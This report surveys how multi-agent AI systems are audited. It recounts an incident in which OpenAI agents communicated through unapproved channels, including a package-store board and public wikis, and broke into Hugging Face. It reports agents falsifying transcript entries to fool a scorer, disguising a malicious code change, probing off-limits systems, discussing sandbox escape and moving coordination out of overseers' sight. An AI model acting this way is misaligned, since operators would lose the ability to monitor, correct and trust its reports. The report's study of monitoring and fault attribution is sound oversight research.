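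The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times and tried to predict them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so errors are probably larger where an agent rarely checked the clock.

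### Relying on AI analysts

The analysis used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided this free and raised the investigators' rate limit for the models tenfold. Most outside auditors could not pay for such an investigation themselves, so they would probably depend on the company under investigation for money as well as data.

Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, often managing layers of subagents. They wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of them. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description,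 and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and it powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. Having a different company's model repeat part of the analysis would have been a useful check, although it would have given a competitor's system access to OpenAI's confidential transcripts.

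### Falsified entries and other limits

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified to show a command or result that didn't match what happened. All the successful cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, such as making a harmless command appear to return the wrong word. The agents said they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. An early search for deception missed this behaviour entirely, and a later one missed at least one known case, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

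OpenAI's account appears to conflict with this. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the agents falsified the information before it reached the logging system, which then stored it correctly. In that case, the transcripts were inaccurate but unaltered, so a tamper-evident log would not have helped.

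The falsified entries cast doubt on individual actions more than on the incident as a whole. Other limits affect different findings:

| Limit | What it weakens most |
|---|---|
| Some messages went through other channels | The total amount of communication, which is a minimum |
| Most transcripts lack some activity, and some lack their endings | Claims that agents never did something; what they finally submitted |
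| About 7% of transcripts contain false entries | What a particular agent did at a particular step |
| Times are estimates | Which of two agents had an idea first |
| AI analysts made errors | The agents' motives; the estimate that 700 joined the attack; the finding that they rarely tried to deceive people |
| OpenAI copied the board after agents had gained administrator access to the store | The belief that nobody had edited or deleted messages |
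| OpenAI set the dates and scope of the investigation | How common such behaviour is in its other runs |

It is well established that the board existed and that the break-in happened. The stored messages are direct evidence of the board, and Hugging Face detected the break-in before it knew who was responsible. The evidence that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much weaker, because it depends on an unreliable analyst finding little deception in incomplete transcripts.

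### More serious communication during training

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed chains of thought from one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unapproved communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, became much more common. A monitor that only counted incidents would therefore have given no warning.

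OpenAI believes the behaviour began with legitimate training, in which its models learn to work together through an official collaboration tool. Agents that share information this way often do better. In rare cases, they also communicated when the tool was switched off. One agent might write a note in shared infrastructure as a memory aid or a test. Another would find it, infer that other agents were present and use the same place to collaborate. OpenAI says training then reinforced this behaviour.

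The evidence for the change in severity is suggestive but limited, because it comes from one training run and OpenAI decided what counted as serious. Cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems also became more common in the training that led to this model. The agents may have become more willing to break rules in general, including those on communication, or sending messages may itself have earned them more reward. OpenAI's review doesn't separate these explanations or establish whether training shaped the agents' shorthand, which researchers can test more directly in small experiments.

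How to prevent such messages depends on why the agents sent them. If the messages earned reward, OpenAI could reduce the problem by blocking unapproved channels during training. But if the agents had become more willing to break rules in general, they might still look for a channel the first time they needed one.

### The message board on a public wiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published a report on another group of agents. These agents were doing web research, and OpenAI allowed them to read websites but not post to them. The agents found that they could still edit some old wikis (websites that visitors can change). Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, infers from the agents' messages that their tasks had a time limit and that they left answers for each other to save time.

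He also summarises the researchers' timeline. The agents made test edits on 11 May and began posting to DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, on 24 May. On 2 June, a moderator removed the posts as spam. Traffic surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in a week, an average of more than one a minute. On 19 June, agents noticed that someone was deleting pages and began to make backup copies. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

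The moderator was thus one of the first people to act on any of this traffic, and had no reason to suspect what it was. In deleting the messages as spam, the moderator was doing the job correctly but also deleting evidence.

Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reports that outside researchers found the posts in late August, about two months after the main activity had ended. According to Willison, the researchers wanted to know whether other AI agents had left traces online after the Hugging Face attack. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of website such agents might be able to write to, and then searched for examples.

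The two investigations had almost opposite strengths:

| | Package store | Public wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Stored messages and agents' transcripts | Public edits and server logs |
| Linking a message to a run | Possible for nearly all sampled messages | Impossible from the public record |
| Agents' reasoning | Available to the investigators | Unavailable |
| Access to the data | OpenAI decided | The researchers published what they had collected |

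Anyone can therefore check the wiki researchers' counts, whereas readers of the Hugging Face investigation have to trust its authors and OpenAI. But the public record contains only what the agents wrote. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, a news report, mentions 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks and notes that the researchers do not fully understand what the agents did. The number of names is also a poor guide to the number of agents, because one agent could use several names and two could use the same one.

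#### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

The researchers used several clues to identify the operator. Reuters reports that about half the users had chosen names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the wiki afterwards. The names are weak evidence because anyone could have typed them, and Azure has many other customers. The employees' visits are stronger evidence, though staff who had heard about the site might have visited out of curiosity.

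Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to examine a broader pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers.

Before publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen. The spokesperson called claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident "false". That denial doesn't address whether anyone else resisted a wider inquiry. The spokesperson also said the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on the Hugging Face incident. This explains why OpenAI's August report left it out, but not why OpenAI had not disclosed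 it separately. After publication, OpenAI said it was investigating, according to *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* (Bonifacic, 2026).

It is unclear how so many agents arrived at the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have reinforced knowledge of the site, so that later agents already had it. OpenAI's account of the package store makes this conceivable, since agents trained while one board existed went on to build another. But nobody outside OpenAI can test the idea without the training records, and a shared habit of searching for the same kind of website could also have led the agents there.

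#### Other websites

Slade Byrd told Fortune (2026) that newly found traces pointed to agent activity both before and after the period in the original report. By 10 September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds were only a handful of posts, and many had no independent confirmation.

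For most of the new sites, the volunteers could read the posts but couldn't tell which company had run the agents. An operator could check its own transcripts for the same text, much as Wijk and colleagues traced messages from the board. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki by then, and it promised a framework for disclosing similar events in the following weeks.

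## What studies of recorded agent conversations have found

The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had unusually full records, but they relied on AI analysts that made mistakes. Other researchers have tested more systematically how well a reader can tell from a log what went wrong between agents. On the most widely used test, the best method in a 2026 comparison identified the responsible agent in about 72 per cent of cases and the exact step at fault in about 53 per cent.

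### What agents write to each other

For *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) collected 41,330 conversations in which three language-model agents worked together on maths, general-knowledge or programming problems. Two people read a random sample of 400 and sorted the content into five categories: answers, reasoning, checks of an answer or its reasoning, references to another agent's work, and statements that an answer had not changed. GPT-4o then labelled all the conversations. Its labels matched the human ones 92 per cent of the time on examples set aside to test it.

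The agents worked under five arrangements. The ranges below cover two models and all three kinds of problem, and the last row combines two similar arrangements:

| Arrangement | Responses with reasoning | With a check | With a reference to another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents answer in turn, no roles | 93–100% | 0–1% | 0–7% |
| Agents answer in turn, with roles | 95–100% | 16–26% | 1–15% |
| Two agents debate before a judge | 95–100% | 30–44% | 21–50% |
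| All agents revise their answers, then agree or vote | 60–93% | 0–10% | 0–30% |

The agents nearly always gave reasons, but except in debates, they seldom checked an answer or referred to each other's work. So if three agents give the same answer, an auditor often can't tell from the text whether the second and third checked it or just repeated it.

Chun and Ahmed also hid one category at a time from the agents to see how much each mattered, but some of the results are hard to believe. In one voting arrangement, statements that an answer had not changed appeared in only 0.05 per cent of responses, yet hiding them reportedly raised accuracy by 35 points. Another reported gain, read as percentage points, would raise accuracy from 35 per cent to 105 per cent. The counts of what agents write are more useful than these estimates of how each category affects accuracy.

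The same caution applies to their headline repair rate of up to 86 per cent, which they achieved by requiring agents to include reasoning, checks and references. That figure comes from one group of cases, which the agents had solved until the researchers hid part of the conversation. Among cases that had failed from the start, the average repair rate was between 4 and 30 per cent, depending on the model and type of problem.

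MAST (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of failures rather than ordinary conversations. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), it covers more than 1,600 traces and 14 types of failure, and suggests that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as individual models' errors. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that MAST's labels apply to whole runs, so an operator could use them to see which failures are common, but not to test whether a method can find the message that caused a failure.

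### Finding the fault in a complete log

Zhang (2025) introduced Who&When, a set of logs from 184 failed runs by groups of language-model agents, to test how well the agent and step responsible for a failure can be identified. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the original tests, the highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for naming the agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the step.

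The step where a mistake occurred is harder to find because the mistake may become visible only much later. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16, another overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was in tenth place, and used the film below it instead. The wrong total appeared at step 19. A reader looking only for the first wrong answer would blame step 19, but the decisive mistake was at step 16.

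DeFA, the method that Deng and colleagues propose, looks for such connections before it assigns blame:

1. A language model works out the log's conventions, such as how requests and results are paired, and a program uses these to link steps.
2. The model adds links wherever a step uses information from an earlier one.
3. It lists suspicious steps, then traces where their information came from and whether later steps repeated or corrected the error.
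4. It picks the step whose correction would most plausibly have turned the failure into a success.

Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with seven other methods, using the same three recent models for each. They also used 300 logs from a newer collection, Who&When Pro:

| Method | Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results in 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| 2026 models reading the whole log at once | Who&When | 62–63% | 15–18% |
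| DeFA with its best model | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| 2026 models reading the whole log at once | Who&When Pro | 67–72% | 68–72% |
| DeFA with its best model | Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Better models alone did little to locate the step, and most of the improvement came from more methodical reading. However, DeFA's advantage nearly disappears if an answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct. By that measure, it scored 71.7 per cent on Who&When, compared with 68.5 per cent for the same model reading the whole log at once. An engineer who will read the surrounding messages anyway may therefore gain little from DeFA. Its lead is also unsettled, because *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy on both halves of Who&When for a different method.

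Audits also depend on what the operator logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it was given to read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) describes a collection that includes those inputs. Removing them lowered accuracy from 62 to 51 per cent in identifying the agent at fault and from 28 to 16 per cent in identifying the step. Without the inputs, a reader can see that one message followed another, but not whether the second agent received the first one's information. In the motor example, a log of outputs alone might not show whether the courier's agent ignored the spending limit or never saw it.

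### Disagreement and planted errors

All these scores are calculated as if each failure had one correct explanation. To test this assumption, In and colleagues had three experts independently label every step in 289 logs of failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, all three blamed only 16.2 per cent, two blamed 27.8 per cent, and a single expert blamed the remaining 56.1 per cent. Some disagreements were about strategy; one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might think it reasonable to start by writing code.

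In and colleagues conclude that earlier tests made language models look worse than they are, because a model could lose marks for a reasonable answer that differed from the official one. They instead asked models to rank suspicious steps and scored how well each ranking matched the experts' combined ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. On shorter logs, the best model scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random rankings. On longer logs, the best score was 0.44, compared with 0.13. The models clearly did better than chance, but 0.44 is still low, and longer logs are closer to what an auditor of a busy fleet would face.

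Combining models from different developers raised the best score on longer logs to 0.50. The models from different developers disagreed with each other more than repeated runs of one model did. This supports using another company's model as a second analyst.

Researchers can avoid arguments about what caused a failure by planting the error themselves. For *Who&When Pro*, they replayed the start of successful runs exactly, introduced an error, and let the agents continue. This produced 12,326 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only those in which the error changed the result from success to failure, so the planted error is known to be the cause.

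But planted errors can leave traces that make them too easy to find. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 runs of ALFAgent, one of the systems in Who&When Pro. In all but one, the agent's written reasoning stopped immediately after the planted error. A rule that blamed the last step with any reasoning, whatever that reasoning said, was therefore right 99.7 per cent of the time. A simple program that counted words in each step, and looked at each step separately, found every error. GPT-4.1, which was not trained on the answers, found 58.8 per cent.

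Xu and Gao trained models on the ALFAgent answers, and those models scored at least 99.7 per cent. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while the untrained models they tested lost at most nine. A company that bought a fault-finding tool because of its high score could end up with one that had learned to find where the test's reasoning stopped instead of where the error was.

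Training on planted errors can be useful. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on runs that researchers had replayed and altered. It beat much larger models by up to 18 per cent on Who&When. Experts provided the answers for Who&When, so the small model must have learned more than the quirks of its own training data.

### Marking each agent's text as it is written

Fault-finders usually need to know which agent wrote each message. That information can disappear when someone copies the agents' joint answer into a report or email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, explain the method of hiding a statistical signature in each agent's wording, which they call Implicit Execution Tracing:

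1. Each agent has a secret key. As it generates text, software uses the key and the preceding few words to make some word fragments slightly more likely and others slightly less.
2. An auditor who holds all the keys tests the finished text against each one.
3. Single fragments reveal little, so the auditor averages the scores over a moving window. A change in which agent's key fits best suggests that another agent has taken over.

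For a window of *w* fragments starting at position *t*, agent *a*'s score is:

*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) × [ *x*ₜ(*a*) + *x*ₜ₊₁(*a*) + … + *x*ₜ₊*w*₋₁(*a*) ]

Here *x* measures how well one fragment fits the agent's key. A long window reduces the effect of chance but blurs the boundaries between agents.

The marking scheme identified authorship with 82 to 87 per cent accuracy. Two existing schemes reached 74 to 84 per cent, and language models that guessed authorship from style and content were right less than a third of the time. In tests on arithmetic and school maths, the marks made no significant difference to the agents' accuracy.

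Recovering the agents' identities provides only some of the information an investigator needs to assign blame. When the agents' names were removed from Who&When logs, models that used the recovered identities named the agent at fault in less than a quarter of cases, compared with 33 to 54 per cent on marked logs with the names intact. The order of authors in a finished text also does not show who instructed whom, because an agent may have shaped the result without writing any of the surviving words.

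The method assumes that every agent applies its mark honestly and that the auditor has a reliable register of keys. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers did not test agents that forge or remove marks. If OpenAI had marked its agents' output, it might have been able to recognise longer posts on the German wiki as its own. The requests on the package-store board would probably have been too short to attribute with confidence.

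### Calculating responsibility by rerunning events

Even a log with every author's name may not settle how to divide responsibility. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a system that has agents record the connections between messages, so that an auditor doesn't have to infer them:

1. An agent signs each message, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends.
2. A recorder stores the messages in a tamper-evident log.
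3. After an accident, the operator defines the outcome to explain, such as a collision, and the software follows the listed connections backwards.
4. It drops any command whose intended effect never contributed to the outcome.
5. It calculates how responsible each agent was, then reruns events without the suspected cause to check that the outcome would probably have been avoided.
6. It compares each agent's conduct with a list of duties. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent both broke a duty and helped cause the outcome.

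The degree of responsibility for a cause is:

***ρ* = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)**

*X* is a minimal set of messages that would have to change to prevent the outcome. *W* is the set of other messages that must stay unchanged for that test to work, and the vertical bars mean the number of messages in a set. Suppose two planning agents each order robot 12 into a closed aisle, and either order alone would have caused the accident. Changing one order would not prevent it, so *X* contains both, *W* is empty, and each planner's degree is 1/2. If only one planner had sent the order, its degree would be 1. The degrees need not add up to 1, because they are not shares of blame.

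The system can also assign responsibility for a missing message. If a supervisor should have ordered robot 12 to stop but didn't, the missing order can be a cause.

#### Results and the choice of duties

Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of agents solving school maths problems, with some planted faults. They measured error as the total difference between the reported and true degrees of responsibility. Audita's average error was 0.159, even without access to the correct answers to the problems. The strongest competing method, which averages the effect of adding each agent to different combinations of the others, had an error of 0.223. A language model that read the log and named one culprit had an error of 0.589.

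This comparison favours Audita because the correct answers are based on Du and Chen's own definition of responsibility. In 138 of 145 failures, they held two kinds of agent jointly responsible: the solver that made the mistake and the aggregator that should have combined the solvers' answers correctly. A reader who can name only one culprit can't be fully right in such cases. The aggregator shares responsibility because the researchers gave it that duty. When they changed only the duties, not the events, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8 per cent of cases. In a real fleet, the operator might both write the list of duties and be under suspicion.

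They also built more than 1,000 simulated incidents, with structures based on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita made no errors on the five main types. This mostly confirms that the software applies its theory correctly, since the answer key uses the same theory. A separate test on 300 accidents with no culprit is more informative. Audita named no culprit in any of them, whereas language models named one every time, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none".

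#### Messages compared with actions

One pair of simulated accidents tests whether messages alone are enough to identify the cause. The two message records are identical, and each contains two commands that both seem capable of causing the harm. Both commands took effect in one accident, but a safety lock stopped the second command in the other. Any method that reads only the messages must give the same verdict for both, so it gets one wrong. Audita distinguished the accidents in every run because it also checked what had physically happened.

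Actions were also the better evidence when agents colluded to shift blame. In 600 simulated incidents, attackers with valid keys arranged events so that harm depended on what an innocent agent did. For example, an attacker might send a dangerous command only if the innocent agent had first sent an ordinary message, then cite that message as its reason. Every signature was valid, and the innocent agent was part of the cause. Audita never found that agent culpable, because it had broken no duty. By rerunning events with the attackers behaving properly, Audita could also identify who had set the trap.

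When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record, the software blamed an innocent agent in all 450 tests. The forgeries did not affect the results when the records were signed. Deleting entries made the results less precise, but the range the software reported always included the true degree of responsibility.

#### What Audita assumes

Audita needs a system that can repeat its earlier behaviour exactly. That is possible in a simulator or with a model that the operator runs under fixed conditions. If another company hosts the model, Audita can only repeat the run many times and estimate the effect. On the fixed logs of Who&When, where it couldn't rerun anything, a reduced version named the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, compared with 41 to 51 per cent for ordinary language-model judges.

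It also assumes that nobody steals the signing keys and that all influence between agents passes through the recorder. Du and Chen tested the effect of breaking the second assumption by moving 31 per cent of the agents' coordination off the record. The amount of responsibility that became invisible averaged 0.157, although the system never blamed anyone too much. Agents using an unapproved message board would break this assumption completely unless the operator found and recorded the board.

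In the motor example, company B's order to the courier would have to list A's order, with its €900 limit, as the message B was acting on. If B also had a registered duty to pass on spending limits, an auditor could establish the breach from the record. The three companies would first have to agree on the duties and on who keeps the record. Computation is another obstacle. The exact calculation takes a second with about eight candidate causes, and each additional candidate doubles the computation.

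### Intervening during the conversation

In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) built a monitor that predicts whether a group of agents will fail and restarts part of the conversation if the risk is too high. They call an agent "rogue" if its mistake could ruin the group's work, even if the agent is honest but confused.

The monitor doesn't interpret the messages. It measures how uncertain the model is when it writes the words that determine its next action, such as the name of a suspect in a detective game. One measure is entropy:

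*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum runs over the possible next words, and *p* is the probability the model gives each one. The entropy is 1 bit if the model gives two suspects a 50 per cent chance each, and about 0.08 bits if it gives one of them 99 per cent and the other 1 per cent. Barbi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on such measures from games whose results they knew.

In the main detective game, one agent knew what the culprit looked like and another had the descriptions of the suspects. With one restart allowed for each agent, the success rate rose by 6.1 points for GPT-4o, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 and 10.3 for Qwen 2.5. Allowing a second restart raised the average gain from 9 to 11.8 points. In a version where all the agents had the same role, the gains were 4.1 to 7 points. Conversations with restarts took 1.4 to 1.9 times as many turns on average.

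The largest reported gain, 20 percentage points, is much less certain. It comes from a game in which agents share a stock of fish and must avoid exhausting it. The stock survived in 7 of 20 test games (35 per cent) without the monitor and 11 of 20 (55 per cent) with it. With so few games, the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap widely. The detective results are better evidence that the method helps, because they come from 180 test games, each run several times.

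Barbi and colleagues read 50 conversations that had triggered the monitor. In 48 per cent, an agent had shared false information. In another 28 per cent, an agent was repeating questions, had lost track of its role or had forgotten something important. They found no clear problem in the remaining 24 per cent. A false alarm in a game adds a few turns, but restarting a conversation between warehouse robots could stop work in an aisle.

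Uncertainty is also a poor guide to deliberate rule-breaking, because an agent may follow a harmful plan confidently. And the monitor needs the model's probabilities, which a message log doesn't contain. An operator who does use such a system should log the conversations it discards. In the fishing game, agents restarted with no memory of the deleted discussion, so an auditor with only their later messages could not tell that anyone had intervened.

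### From staged tasks to working fleets

Tests of fault-finding start with a run that has already failed, as *CatchBench* (2026) notes of Who&When Pro, so they don't measure whether a tool can pick out failures among thousands of successful runs or how many false alarms it would raise. In a working fleet, a bad result may go unnoticed for weeks, and an operator would have to find the failed run before working out which agent caused the failure.

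Results on planted errors can also be a poor guide to errors that agents make by themselves. Xu and Gao examined AFTraj, a test with 108 planted failures and 55 natural ones. GPT-4.1 and a program that looked only at the words in the current message each found 82 of the 163, or about half. But the program found 66 per cent of the planted failures and only 20 per cent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48 per cent of the planted failures and 55 per cent of the natural ones. The type of task explains part of this difference, because all the failures in programming tasks were planted. Even so, an operator who compared only the overall scores would not know that the program might miss four out of five natural failures.

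Scale is also a problem. Logs in the longer half of Who&When contain about 29 model responses on average. Experts in the study by In and colleagues needed 31 minutes for a log of about 33 steps. At that rate, one person would need roughly 1,100 hours to read the 70,000 messages from OpenAI's package store, not counting files. Software has to do most of the reading, but its accuracy on a few dozen steps is weak evidence of its accuracy on a conversation among hundreds of agents that lasts for days.

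Some findings should carry over better than the scores. Explaining an agent's response requires knowing what it received, however long the log is. Identical messages can also precede different physical events, in a warehouse as well as in a simulator. An operator can act on both points by storing agents' inputs and independent records of their actions. Before relying on a fault-finding tool, the operator could also test it on the fleet's own runs, including successful ones, to learn how often it blames an agent that did nothing wrong.

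## Experiments in which agents develop their own signals

The fault-finding methods in the previous section all rely on messages that people can read. Agents that train together may stop writing such messages if their reward depends only on finishing the task. In a 2019 experiment with two translation programs, joint training cut the overlap between their messages and correct English by more than half, while their score on the task rose by half. Simple changes to the reward then restored most of the overlap, and the score rose further.

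### How reward gives a signal its meaning

Researchers often study learned signals in a referential game, in which one agent has to tell another which object it has seen. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) traces the design to the signalling game of the philosopher David Lewis. A minimal version has two crates, one red and one blue, and two signals, A and B:

1. A program picks one crate as the target and shows it to the speaker.
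2. The speaker sends A or B. At first, it chooses at random.
3. The listener sees both crates and the signal, but not which crate is the target. It picks one, also at random at first.
4. If the listener picks the target, both agents receive a reward, and training makes both choices more likely in the same situation.

Suppose that sending A for red happens to earn slightly more rewards in the early rounds. The speaker then sends A for red more often, so the listener does better by picking red after A. The two habits reinforce each other until they are stable, and A has no meaning beyond these habits.

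The opposite code would earn the same reward, so a second training run could end with A meaning blue. With ten objects and ten signals, there are 3,628,800 equally good codes. An auditor who has worked out one fleet's signals may therefore have to start again with another fleet, or with the same fleet after retraining.

### Learning by trial and learning through the channel

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways of training such signals. In one, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), an agent treats a message like any other action. Its neural network estimates the future reward from each possible message, and the agent usually sends the one with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another at random. It then corrects its estimates using the reward it receives. Learning is slow because a useful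 message brings no reward until the receiver has learned to use it, and by then the sender may have learned to avoid it.

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) gives the sender more precise feedback:

1. During training, the sender transmits a number that can take any value, not a fixed symbol.
2. Software adds random noise and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
3. The receiver acts on it, and the software calculates the error in the receiver's estimate of the reward.
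4. The software traces that error back through the receiver's network, across the channel and into the sender's network. This produces a gradient, which indicates how a small change in the message would have changed the error.
5. Both networks adjust. After training, the sender rounds each number to 0 or 1.

The noise matters because it pushes the numbers towards the two ends of the range, so that little information disappears in the rounding.

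One test was a riddle about prisoners who visit a room one at a time, in random order, and can communicate only by leaving a light switch on or off. They win if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited. With three agents, both methods found the best strategy within 5,000 games. With four, DIAL did best when all the agents used copies of one network, while RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate. In another game, each agent saw a handwritten digit and had to identify its partner's digit from four one-bit messages. DIAL agents developed a binary code for the digits, but RIAL agents did not.

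Foerster and colleagues worked out from 1,000 games with three agents that, after the second day, the switch's position indicated whether one or two prisoners had already visited the room. To decode it, the researchers needed to know who had been in the room as well as how the switch was set, so an auditor with only a list of "on" and "off" would have had much less information.

They suggest that robots could learn together in a simulator, with unrestricted communication, and then use only a narrow channel when they are working. The operator would then need to keep the simulator records, because the robots' working logs would contain the signals but not necessarily the situations that gave them meaning. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) warns that learned protocols are often brittle and hard to interpret, which makes them difficult to debug or trust.

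### When signals resemble language

Several early papers reported that agents had developed something like human language without being taught any. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) examined when this happens. One agent, the answerer, saw an object that had one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, which made 64 possible objects. The other, the questioner, had to find out two of these attributes, such as colour and shape, in two rounds of question and answer. Both agents received the same reward, and the symbols they exchanged had no meaning at the start.

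The researchers trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest. In every arrangement, the agents became perfect on the objects they had trained on, but their success on new objects varied widely:

| Symbols for questions and answers | Both attributes right, new objects | What the symbols meant |
|---|---|---|
| 64 and 64 | 25.6% | The answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own code |
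| 3 and 12 | 38.5% | An answer's meaning depended on the round and on the other answer |
| 3 and 4, answerer without memory | 74.4% | Each question stood for one attribute, and each answer for one value of it |

Only the last arrangement produced signals whose meanings a person could list. Question Y asked for the shape, and answer 2 to that question always meant "square". The answerer had no memory, so it could not tell the first round from the second and had to use its symbols the same way in both.

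The test was small. The percentages are consistent with 78 cases (13 objects with six tasks each), so the figures could easily have been different with other objects. But the contrast between the first and last arrangements is large, and the researchers could explain it by examining the codes. A perfect score on familiar tasks doesn't show that agents have developed a language people can learn. The experiment suggests that operators could make learned signals more readable by limiting what agents can send and remember, although a small vocabulary alone was not enough.

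### The Facebook negotiation experiment

The best-known case of agents departing from English is a side result in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a study by Facebook's AI researchers. Two agents had to divide a small collection of books, hats and balls. The items had different values for each agent, and neither knew the other's values. Each agent could score up to 10 points, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree.

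The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a neural network to imitate them. They then trained one agent further by rewarding it for its score in negotiations against a fixed copy of the imitator. They kept the copy fixed because the agents had moved away from human language when both were updated. After every four updates based on reward, they made one based on imitation.

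The rewarded agent averaged 7.1 points against the imitator's 4.2. Its language stayed close to the human examples. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts people's words, rose from 5.47 to 5.86, and Lewis and colleagues note that even this increase may reflect a change in negotiating strategy rather than worse English.

Some agents wrote fluent English but still deceived, feigning interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later "compromise" by giving it up. An auditor could have read the whole conversation and still misjudged which items were valuable to the agent.

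The strange messages that made the experiment famous came from runs in which the agents got no reward for keeping to English. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example "i i can i i i everything else", which Kahn translates as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained at the time that agents could repeat a word to indicate a quantity. This reading is plausible, but a few translated lines don't establish how consistently the agents used the code.

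In July 2017, newspapers falsely reported that Facebook had shut the agents down in alarm. Facebook had already described the divergence and its solution in its June announcement. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team stopped those runs because it wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and then rewarded the agents for using English correctly.

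Kahn describes a similar alarm in early 2026 over Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some posts appeared to ask for private channels. A researcher who investigated the three most popular screenshots linked two to human accounts that marketed messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that didn't exist. Even a genuine request for a secret language would be weak evidence that agents had one, and testing what their signals do would provide better evidence.

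### Testing whether a signal matters

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages vary with what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a message changes another agent's behaviour. In a referential game, the agents can't succeed reliably without both. In a warehouse, a receiver may have other sources of information, so its success doesn't show that it used the messages.

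Suppose robot 12 can see whether an aisle is clear or blocked, and sends signal A or B to robot 7. An auditor who knows the state of the aisle each time finds these proportions in the log:

| | Signal A | Signal B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle clear | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Aisle blocked | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Mutual information measures how much the signal reduces uncertainty about the state:

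***I* = Σ *p*(*s*, *m*) log₂ [ *p*(*s*, *m*) / ( *p*(*s*) *p*(*m*) ) ]**

Here *p*(*s*, *m*) is the proportion of cases with state *s* and signal *m*, and the sum covers all four combinations. If the signal were unrelated to the state, each combination would have a proportion of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The calculation is:

*I* = 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits

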